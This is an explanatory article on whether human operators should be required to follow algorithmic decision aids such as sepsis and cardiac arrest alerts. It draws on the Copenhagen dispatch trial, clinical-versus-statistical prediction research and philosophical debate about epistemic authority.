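# Requiring human operators to follow algorithmic decision aids, and what reliance does to their expertise

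## What it means to require an operator to follow an alert

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation about a case they are handling. Hospitals use them to warn nurses of sepsis, emergency call centres to warn dispatchers of cardiac arrest, and airlines to warn pilots of collision. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on the case. Some workplaces let operators treat the output as advice, while in others a rule, an employer or the software obliges them to act on it, or puts them at a disadvantage if they do not. Engineers, physicians, lawyers and philosophers disagree about when such an obligation is justified, and US legislators have begun to write bills about it.

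Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were failing and that the usual volume of fluid could overload her body and flood her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

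This is Hart's account, as reported in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* uses "reportedly" or "purportedly" in nearly every clause of its summary, and nobody can now establish what the fluids would have done. The source of the obligation is clearer. The software displayed a flag, the hospital had attached a protocol to such flags, and a senior colleague insisted on following it.

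### Deference, trust and reliance

The flag was an alert, a decision aid's message that a case needs a particular action now. If Hart had followed it and given the fluids against his own reading of the patient, he would have deferred to the system. Deference means acting on a system's output because it is the system's, even when one's own judgement differs. It is compelled when a rule, an employer, a software design or a threat of sanction requires it. Hart instead overrode the alert. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill still before Congress when its sponsors published it, defines an override as "making a decision contrary to such output".

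A nurse who sees a sepsis alert, examines the patient and concludes that the patient has sepsis has used the decision aid without deferring to it. To an observer, her conduct looks the same as deference. An observer could see a difference only in disagreement cases, where the operator's own judgment would lead her to act differently from what the system recommends. These are also the only cases in which a duty to follow the system changes what the operator does.

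Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See (2004), in their review *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance unless something intervenes, such as a lack of time to switch the system on. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people may also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. Under a mandate, a nurse can follow every alert and believe none of them, so a hospital can learn very little from a high compliance rate about whether its staff find the system credible.

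People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Automation bias is a form of over-reliance, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not detect it. People can make both kinds of error without being required to follow the system. An operator who follows a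 system because she has good grounds to think it is better than her at a task is not showing automation bias, since she has made a judgement about evidence.

### Degrees of compulsion

Between free advice and an unbreakable block lie several arrangements, here in rising order of force.

1. The output is advice only. A dispatcher sees a message on the screen and may carry on with the call as before.
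2. The operator must acknowledge the alert. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) instructs a ward nurse who receives one to notify the provider, who directs the care, and to document having done so.
3. The operator must give a reason to override. A prescribing program might hold an order until the physician types in why the warning does not apply.
4. The operator must get a superior's permission, for example a physician's approval before a nurse skips the blood test that a sepsis alert calls for.
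5. The operator must comply or face a sanction. A county could discipline a caseworker who closes a case that a risk score marks for investigation. Airline pilots, with narrow exceptions, have a duty to fly the manoeuvre that a collision-avoidance system commands.
6. The operator cannot override at all, because of a hard stop, a software block that prevents anyone from going ahead against the output.

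Operators and managers do not always agree on which of these applies. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure it was wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report, she understood that overriding it required a physician's approval and that she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The medical center told the Journal that the protocol was recommended, not required, and that it does not discipline anyone for an override unless the decision is "blatantly against standards of care". Both accounts may be honest, because a nurse in the middle of a shift acts on the rule as she understands it, even if the written policy is different.

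The same article reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a union. Of these, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the system, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. Because the union campaigns for a right to override and the figures rest on nurses' own understanding of their rules, the survey is decent evidence that all three arrangements exist but weaker evidence of how common each is.

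Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the operator's share of causal responsibility as H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the operator's action, Y is the system's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is 1 when the action is independent of the classification and 0 when the classification completely determines it. If a system issues alerts in half of all cases and the operator departs from its classification one time in ten, whether or not it has issued an alert, the ratio is about 0.47. The ratio is 0 under a hard stop that dictates the action, but it is also 0 for an operator who is free to override the system and never does, so the measure cannot distinguish required from voluntary compliance.

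### Pressure without a rule

An employer can keep the override button and still discourage staff from using it. Software logs who followed which alert, and a manager who uses those logs in performance reviews makes following alerts a performance target. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, who sponsored the Right to Override Act, evidently had this in mind. Their bill forbids reprisals for an override, including an adverse evaluation, a more burdensome schedule or a lost promotion, and it restricts the sharing of "override data" about identifiable professionals. The bill doesn't indicate how often employers use such data in this way.

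Fear of liability works in a similar way. Liz Ortega, a member of the California Assembly, told Capitol Weekly that health workers get blamed if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it. Her bill, AB 2575, would have banned retaliation against workers for relying, or not relying, on a clinical decision aid. A critic objected that it would shield a clinician whose override had harmed a patient, and Ortega replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he found its evidentiary standard impractical and thought the labor commissioner unqualified to judge clinical care. He did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities, clinics and physicians, from January 2027, to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' independent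 judgement where a decision aid informs care.

Clinicians can feel pressure to follow an alert even when their employer doesn't require it. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Dr. Patel, a hospital physician in Illinois, describes colleagues who started antibiotics because an alert had flagged possible infection, although the clinical picture did not clearly support it. He calls this an "error of deference" and attributes it partly to clinicians feeling that they must justify inaction once an alert is on the record. Dr. Brodkin, responding in the same article, thinks this overlooks how badly clinicians reason unaided when they are tired and interrupted. Brodkin also sees an advantage in staff responding to the same signals across shifts and sites. Both physicians write from experience and give no figures.

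### Why an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts

How reasonable it is to require operators to act on every alert depends heavily on the share of alerts that are true. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it is the figure an operator facing an alert most needs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system or person detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that they leave unflagged.

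Positive predictive value depends on both the system and how common the condition is. The table shows results for the same hypothetical system, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, in two groups of 10,000 patients.

| | Rare condition (1 in 100) | Common condition (1 in 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 1,800 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| False alerts | 495 | 400 |
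| Positive predictive value | 90 of 585, or 15% | 1,800 of 2,200, or 82% |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. In the rare case, however, 9,900 people do not have the condition and only 100 do, so the system produces 495 false alerts and 90 true ones. About five alerts in six are false. For true alerts to equal false ones at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.1%. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading here because it is about 95% despite the false alerts, and a system that never issued an alert would score 99%.

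Emergency services often have to detect conditions this rare. *To explain or not to explain*, a paper on explainability in clinical decision aids, reports that cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls to the emergency line in Copenhagen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran a trial of cardiac arrest alerts there, described in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Albert Wu of Johns Hopkins, who co-authored a study of a newer sepsis system, said in the American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that most earlier systems had "guessed wrong much more often than they get it right". A system with respectable sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong that often when the condition is rare.

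A duty to act on alerts can be justified even when their positive predictive value is low. Whether it is depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless action, and signal detection theory, the framework that Douer and Meyer use, makes the comparison exact. With 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, acting on all of them is better than ignoring all of them if a missed case is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless action. A blood draw like the one Beebe performed may well pass that test. Giving fluids to a patient on dialysis may not, and an average over all patients would not show this. According to the theory, an operator who has information of her own does better to treat the alert as one more piece of evidence than to follow or ignore every alert. She should act on weaker signs when there is an alert and require stronger signs when there is none.

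### Following warnings and following silence

A rule to "follow the system" can require operators to act when the system issues an alert, and it can also forbid them to act without one. The second requirement would prevent a dispatcher from treating a call as a cardiac arrest unless the system issued an alert, however the caller sounded. The hospital protocols described above impose only the duty to act on an alert.

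The two duties carry different risks. In the rare-condition column, a duty to act exposes up to 495 patients to a needless intervention. A duty to stand down covers the 9,415 patients without an alert, of whom 10 have the condition, and it means missing any of those 10 whom an operator would have caught unaided. The aid is right about 99.9% of the patients without an alert (its negative predictive value). Yet each error may be a death, and an operator's independent suspicion is most valuable when the aid misses a case. One can therefore consistently support a duty to act and reject a duty to stand down.

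Psychologists separate the two responses as well. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called acting on an alert "compliance" and taking no action when there is no alert "reliance", a narrower meaning than the everyday one. In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are correct, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alert is correct. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested this on 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red cue for "threat" and a green one for "no threat". Changing the reliability of the green cue did not affect responses to the red cue. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students stopped using the green cue to decide that a grid was safe, although 90% of green cues were correct. If that carries over to hospital wards, false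 alerts also lead staff to stop trusting the absence of an alert.

Other evidence suggests that people rely too much on the absence of an alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to issue an alert than when they worked without software. The setting differed from that of Wiczorek and colleagues, whose students had ample opportunity to learn how far to trust the cues because they received feedback after every image and half of the images contained the target. Few workplaces offer that opportunity. The prescribing result does establish that the absence of an alert can change what people do even when they have no duty to stand down.

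### Three positions

The first position is that operators should have to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner who knows of a more reliable source should "align her verdicts" with it. This is a claim about what she ought to conclude, and more argument is needed to justify disciplining her if she does not. The second position is that the operator should have the final decision and be accountable for it, which is broadly the aim of the Right to Override Act. The third is that the operator must follow the system in specified circumstances and may override it in others, for instance when she can point to a relevant fact that the system did not take into account, as Hart believed he could with the catheter.

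The disagreement is partly about whether operators pick the right cases to override, and whether a system that does better on average also does better in the cases where it and the operator disagree. Past attempts to enforce compliance offer some evidence on both questions. The disagreement is also about who is responsible for the harm when an operator follows a wrong alert or overrides a right one. A third issue is operators' skill, which they may lose through lack of unaided practice (deskilling) or never acquire if they trained with the system from the start (never-skilling). Without that skill, they may be unable to tell when to override an alert, which would make the right to do so much less useful.

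## A worked case: cardiac arrest alerts in the Copenhagen emergency call centre

Copenhagen's emergency medical service has tested cardiac arrest alerts on live calls, and we can use its published figures to estimate what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert. A dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to give the patient chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) until the ambulance arrives. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an ethics assessment of the Copenhagen system.

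The project began in 2016, when the service met Corti, a Danish start-up with speech-recognition software. The service had just studied 1,300 recorded calls to find out why dispatchers miss cardiac arrests. The service's presentation *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017) estimates that the region has about 1,300 arrests a year, of which 230 to 250 go unrecognised until the ambulance crew reaches the patient.

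### How the alerts work

The software turns the conversation into text, and a classifier uses the words so far to estimate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. It updates the estimate every second and displays an alert once the probability passes a threshold. If the caller says that the patient is unconscious, the estimate rises, and if the caller then mentions blue lips, it rises again and the alert appears. An earlier version also used background sounds, because the gasping that often follows an arrest is a strong sign of one. Passing buses and scraping chairs set off too many false alerts, so the developers restricted the system to words. They still favoured sensitivity over specificity because they thought a missed arrest was much worse than a false alert.

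Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, first tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. The later trial used the same model, without retraining, on 169,049 live calls, of which 1,110 concerned arrests. The table compares the model with the dispatchers in both periods.

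| | Model, 2014 | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, 2018–19 | Dispatchers, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The model did as well on live calls as on the old recordings, although models often do worse on new data. The dispatchers' figures were better in the second period, so the model's lead in sensitivity shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 7.5.

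These figures leave out the calls that the model never processed. The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 74.7% of them because the servers were too small for the load. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime affected arrests and other calls equally. If so, the model flagged only about 63% of all arrests phoned in (85.0% of 74.7%), fewer than the 77.5% that dispatchers recognised. A centre with that much downtime needs dispatchers who can recognise an arrest unaided, whether or not it requires them to follow alerts.

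### The randomised trial

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019 and tested whether seeing the alerts changed what dispatchers did. When the model flagged a call, a random number program assigned it to the intervention arm, where the alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen, or to the control arm, where the software recorded the alert without showing it. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

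Zicari and colleagues instead say that a dispatcher who saw an alert was to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. That would require dispatchers to check the alert without deferring to it, whereas sending vehicles at once means acting on the alert itself. The two papers share authors, and neither explains the discrepancy.

The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible for the trial. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of these and not in the other 2,661. The researchers then excluded 4,588 calls. Of those, 4,283 were false alerts, with no matching arrest in the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry. The other 305 included repeat calls about the same incident, calls forwarded from other services and calls in which somebody had started CPR before phoning. That left 654 arrests to analyse.

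Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they could see the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in 64.8% of the arrests with visible alerts and 61.9% of the others, which was also not a significant difference. They recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so seeing the alert seems to have made very little difference to their speed.

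Blomberg and colleagues' conclusion that "it appears that dispatchers did not comply with alerts" is probably too strong. Dispatchers in the control arm recognised nine in ten of these arrests without help, so an alert could have changed the outcome in only a few cases. At the control arm's rate, dispatchers in the intervention arm would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests, but they missed 22. The alerts may have helped them recognise eight of those 30 arrests, or none, since the difference could be due to chance.

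The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but from a starting point of 90.5%, even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5. The counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse with alerts to 7 points better. The same dispatchers also worked in both arms, and what they learned from the alerts may have improved their performance on calls without them.

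Dispatchers had little chance to learn how far to trust the system. They had an hour's training at a staff meeting and a one-month pilot, and Blomberg and colleagues concede that they should have provided more. Over 16 months, the system showed 2,581 alerts to about 65 dispatchers. That is roughly 40 each, of which about seven were true. Ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers how a case had turned out.

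### Why the model cannot miss an arrest in the trial

Both arms contain only arrests that the model had already flagged, so its score among them is 100% by construction and can't be fairly compared with the dispatchers' 93.1% or 90.5%. A chart in the paper shows the model ahead of the dispatchers throughout the call, but it is based on these same arrests. The fair comparison is over all processed calls, where the model scored 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%.

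The selection also explains why dispatchers did so much better in the control arm than over all arrests, because calls whose words point clearly to an arrest are easier for both the model and people. The model missed about 165 of the 1,110 arrests, and a duty to act on alerts would not have helped those patients. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later analysis of the missed arrests. The caller described some other condition in 31% of them and normal breathing in 28%, and there was a language barrier in 23%. Some dispatchers speak English or German as well as Danish, which gives them an advantage over a model trained only on Danish calls.

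### What "extreme obedience" would have done

Blomberg and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if dispatchers had followed every alert, a scenario they call "extreme obedience". Dispatchers missed 22 flagged arrests in the intervention arm and 32 in the control arm, where they could not see the alerts. If they had seen and followed every alert, they would have caught all 54.

Following every alert would have added 1,519 full emergency responses. In the other 2,764 of the 4,283 false alerts, the patient got a full response anyway, presumably because the dispatcher thought the call serious for another reason. The number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. The paper gives no comparable figure for the physician-staffed vehicles, which would also have had to go.

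Dividing 1,519 by 54 gives about 28 needless full responses for each extra arrest recognised, so only about one in 29 of the calls that full compliance would have changed was an arrest. The model's overall positive predictive value was 17.8%, or more than one in six, so its alerts were considerably less reliable when the dispatcher had judged otherwise. Full compliance would still have been worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless full response, and many people would accept that when the patient may die within minutes.

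The ratio is rough because its two numbers come from different sets of calls. The 1,519 responses come from all the false alerts, but the 54 arrests come only from the 654 calls with true alerts that remained after exclusions. The 305 other excluded calls also had true alerts, and the paper does not report how many of those arrests dispatchers missed. If they missed arrests in these calls at the same rate, full compliance would have caught about 25 more, and the ratio would fall to about 19. In some of these calls, though, CPR was already under way, so recognition would have added little.

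Obeying the alerts would also have saved time in the arrests that dispatchers did recognise, because the alert came about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. The ratio of 28 does not include this gain. But a dispatcher who obeys a false alert may have the caller start compressions on a person whose heart is beating. Prolonged compressions can break ribs, although Zicari and colleagues expect that a conscious patient would soon resist.

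This doesn't show how many people would have lived. Dispatchers started CPR instructions in only about seven in ten of the arrests they recognised, and the caller then had to carry them out. Zicari and colleagues say survival after an arrest outside hospital is generally below 10%. At 10%, about five of the 54 patients would have survived, including any who would have survived without earlier recognition. This is only a rough guide, because early CPR raises the odds of survival. The service's 2017 plans included measuring the effect on survival, but its researchers later told the assessment team that this would have required several centres or about eight years.

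### What the ethics assessment said about a duty to follow

The assessment by Zicari and colleagues has about 40 authors, including philosophers, lawyers, physicians and engineers. They describe their team as independent, but they also describe the work as a "self-assessment" carried out jointly with the system's main stakeholder. Blomberg and Christensen, who ran the trial, are co-authors. The team kept the vendor out of the process and reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data, which gives the numbers a second check, but their interpretation of those numbers is less independent.

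The authors argue that an arrest missed because a dispatcher ignored a correct alert harms the patient as much as one missed for any other reason. Since the model detects more arrests, they expect that letting dispatchers ignore it "will result in more deaths overall" than compelling them to follow it. But they also list an incorrect system overruling a correct dispatcher among the biggest risks. They call the conflict between autonomy and accuracy a "true dilemma" and do not recommend either rule.

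Their expectation about deaths goes further than the evidence, because the trial did not count deaths. Higher sensitivity alone cannot settle the question because, as they acknowledge, a patient elsewhere may wait longer while an ambulance attends a false alert. Nobody measured this harm, though it may well be small given the 2.7% increase in dispatches.

The assessment suggests several reasons why the alerts had so little effect. Dispatchers may have distrusted a system that gave no reasons, grown tired of false alerts or felt that the alerts exposed their mistakes. They were also consulted on the alert's design and may have preferred one that put little pressure on them. The assessment presents these explanations as hypotheses to verify, but its recommendations state as fact that the trial showed "an important lack of trust". The trial did not measure trust, and the small number of disagreement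 cases could explain its result just as well.

They also worry that a dispatcher who has to justify ignoring an alert may find it easier to accept it, and that over time she may pay less attention and lose some of her ability to judge calls herself. The assessment has no data on this prediction. One of its suggestions is to warn dispatchers when a call falls outside the range of calls used to train the model, so that they know when to rely on their own judgement.

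### After the trial

The centre put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial results appeared. An AI catalogue from the Capital Region of Denmark, *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), describes it as permanent decision support, under a headline that credits AI with saving more lives. Freddy Lippert, the emergency service's director and a co-author of the trial, says in the catalogue that the system makes it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That figure describes what the model can detect, whereas the trial found no significant gain when dispatchers could use the alerts as they chose. It is unclear whether the centre still uses the system in 2026.

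Juul Grabmayr and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2024 and found no other randomised trial of any method for helping dispatchers to recognise arrests. They describe a Swedish model tested on 851 recorded arrests. Over the whole call, it recognised about as many as dispatchers did, but 52 were caught only by the model and 38 only by dispatchers. Requiring dispatchers to act on alerts would have added the 52, while requiring them to stand down when there was no alert would have lost the 38.

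The review also covers a Danish service that trained its dispatchers to use an existing question protocol on every call. Recognition of cardiac arrest rose from 82% to 93%. This 11-point gain was larger than the Copenhagen model's 7.5-point lead over dispatchers, but the study was observational, so something other than the training may have contributed.

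## The case for requiring operators to follow the more accurate system

The Copenhagen assessment predicted more deaths if dispatchers could ignore alerts than if they had to follow them. Psychologists and philosophers had developed the general argument for that view decades earlier, while debating whether trained experts or simple formulas make better predictions. The strongest version of the argument has three premises.

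1. On the cases it covers, the system errs less often than the operator.
2. Operators cannot reliably tell which of the system's outputs are wrong.
3. The people whom the service exists to help have a claim to the fewest errors it can achieve.
4. The service should therefore require operators to follow the system.

The argument fails without the second premise, because a less accurate operator can still improve on a more accurate system. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no cases the operator is right in 800 and the system in 900, and that they disagree in 200. One of them must be right in each disagreement, so the system is right in 150 of these cases and the operator in 50. If she always follows the system, 100 errors remain. If she overrides it in 40 of the disagreements chosen at random, she will be right in about a quarter of them, or 10, and wrong in 30, which raises the errors to about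 120. If she chooses well and is right in 25 of the 40, the errors fall to 90. Overriding reduces errors only if she is right in more than half of the cases she chooses.

In the first premise, "fewest errors" also has to mean the least total harm from errors. By a raw count, the published rates imply about 4,500 errors for the Copenhagen model on the calls it processed and about 900 for the dispatchers, but most of the model's errors were false alerts.

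### Statistical against clinical prediction

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the dispute as one between clinical prediction, where a person weighs the evidence in her head, and statistical prediction, where a formula combines it. He found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same evidence, and the clinicians were not more accurate in any of them. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), the philosophers Bishop and Trout report that almost every clear comparison since then has supported him.

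Most of the formulas are simple weighted sums of the form P = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …, where each c is a cue, such as a person's age, and each w is its weight. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which predicts whether a violent offender will offend violently again, adds up scores for twelve cues, including failure on an earlier conditional release and alcohol abuse.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed about a hundred comparisons in 1989 and reached the same conclusion. The largest count comes from a meta-analysis that Grove and Meehl summarised in 1996 and Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. It included only studies in which people and a formula made predictions about the same individual cases, and in which the formula had no more information than the people, who often had more. Bishop and Trout give the 1996 totals in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. The search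 found 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on outcomes that included medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two did about equally well in another 64, and the people were more accurate in eight. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl put them down to chance and to the people's extra information.

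This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced person must be more accurate than a formula. It is weaker evidence for a mandate, since nearly half of the studies found the two about equally accurate, and in such cases a hospital can't justify overruling its nurses on grounds of accuracy. Across the full meta-analysis, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The results also describe a large class of formulas, so the developers of a particular sepsis alert still have to show that it is more accurate than the nurses who will receive it.

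Bishop and Trout reject the common complaint that these comparisons are unfair to experts, who can use impressions that no formula can take in. They argue that a clinician can usually turn an impression into a number. One formula for predicting how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital included the clinician's own rating of the patient's insight into their illness, and it predicted better than the clinician did. They also cite research finding that admissions officers and parole boards tend to predict worse from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone. If this is right, an operator under a mandate would observe the patient or listen to the caller and record what she notices, and the formula would weigh that information.

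Some of the same research supports the second premise. *Data integration in legal evaluations* (Faust, 1989) presents evidence that people struggle to detect patterns among even two or three variables, and that more data does not necessarily make their judgements more accurate. People's confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. Bishop and Trout describe a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to name the most frequent cause of death in the United States and to state the odds that they were right. Those who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. An operator who overrides the system whenever she feels sure would therefore be wrong much more often than she expects.

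People could correct this if they learned how their judgements turned out, but they often don't find out. An admissions officer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. The Copenhagen dispatchers were in a similar position, since ambulance crews had no structured way to report back to them. This explanation also limits the premise, because operators who got prompt and complete feedback might learn to tell when the system is wrong.

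### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to following a formula every time. Suppose a formula predicts very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema in a given week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula's prediction. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, and nobody could list in advance all the rare events that might matter. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted in 1989 that a clinician who spots such a fact can, in principle, beat the formula.

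Bishop and Trout accept this too, but reply that people make exceptions too often. In several studies, researchers gave people a formula's prediction and let them depart from it, sometimes after telling them that the formula was more reliable than experts. The participants saw too many cases as exceptions, and predicted less accurately than if they had simply followed the formula. Expertise usually made no difference. Bishop and Trout blame the ease with which people invent causal stories. Once a person can explain why a case is different, she feels that she understands it, whether or not the explanation is true. They advise resisting the urge to override "well beyond what intuitively seems reasonable", and quote Meehl's view that one should depart from a well-tested formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg and otherwise "very, very seldom". The studies they cite date from 1966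 to 1984, and later research on actual overrides has had more mixed results.

They make an exception for an expert who has a theory with a proven record and sees that it bears on the case, especially if the theory relies on a cue that the formula leaves out. Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids in Nevada seems to fit. Physicians understand well why a large volume of fluid is dangerous for someone whose kidneys have failed, and by his account the protocol left out the catheter. A caseworker who feels that a family "doesn't seem the type" has no such theory. So even the strongest advocates of formulas would allow some overrides, but they reject using the operator's sense of conviction to decide which ones.

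They go further and defend using a formula even in a setting where nobody has tested it. Their example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which researchers developed mainly on psychiatric patients in Canada. They would use it to assess violent offenders in India if there were no time to test it there, because nobody has tested unaided judgement in that setting either, and the formula has done better in comparable ones. The difficulty is knowing which settings are comparable. Calls in English, for instance, were not comparable with the Danish calls used to train the Copenhagen model.

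### What the people served have a claim to

The third premise is moral. A patient whose heart has stopped may die if the dispatcher misses the arrest, while the dispatcher loses very little by following an alert she would rather ignore. If a hospital knows that fewer patients die under one way of working, it needs a serious reason to choose the other, and its staff's professional pride doesn't seem serious enough. Bishop and Trout make a similar point about parole, where a less reliable method keeps harmless people in prison and releases some who go on to commit violent crimes.

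The premise is most convincing when the system judges a matter of fact, such as whether a heart has stopped, and less convincing when it recommends a treatment. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced physician prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding after bad experiences with it. Clinical guidelines allow either choice. Which one would be a mistake depends partly on how much the patient minds each risk, so the system's lower error rate does not settle what to do. An advocate of mandates could reasonably exclude such cases and require operators to follow the system only in detection and prediction.

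### Whether an accurate system has authority

Philosophers have a more general account of why a person should sometimes set her own reasons aside. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons the authority has already weighed, so a person should not simply add the directive to those reasons. She has grounds to accept the authority if she will act better on the reasons that apply to her by following it than by working them out herself. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended the idea from action to belief.

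Suppose a sepsis model has already taken a patient's temperature into account. A nurse who discounts its alert because the temperature looks normal is counting the temperature twice. If she follows alerts only when she would have reached the same conclusion anyway, she will do no better with the system than without it. Raz's view explains why treating the alert as one opinion among several can waste its greater accuracy. But the view excludes only the reasons that the alert already reflects. A fact the system never received, such as the dialysis catheter, still counts in full, so on this view too a broken leg justifies an override.

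Bjerring and Busch make a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They think it is arguably only a matter of time before AI systems surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. Practitioners will then, they argue, have a "prima facie epistemic and professional obligation" to align their verdicts with the system's. Other considerations can outweigh a prima facie obligation, and Bjerring and Busch argue that physicians who meet this one will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. Advocates of mandates can therefore cite the paper on what a physician should believe, but it also gives a reason to hesitate before requiring physicians to follow the system.

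Grote and Berens (2020) offer a milder version, which Pozzi and colleagues discuss. A dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. Grote and Berens say that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", since it has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians and been checked against them. They also say that the dermatologist will find it hard to know how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. Their claim falls well short of a duty to defer, because keeping her own classification could also be reasonable.

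Some philosophers deny that an AI system can be an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argued in 2024 that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack, however accurate their predictions. In their view, a person and a system can together count as an expert, but only if the person has properly mastered the system. Another objection is that authorities tell others what they believe, whereas a system has no beliefs or intentions. Rico Hauswald, in his work on "artificial epistemic authorities", replies that human authorities do not always believe what they pass on. A teacher who doubts a theory can still teach it correctly, and her pupils can learn it from her.

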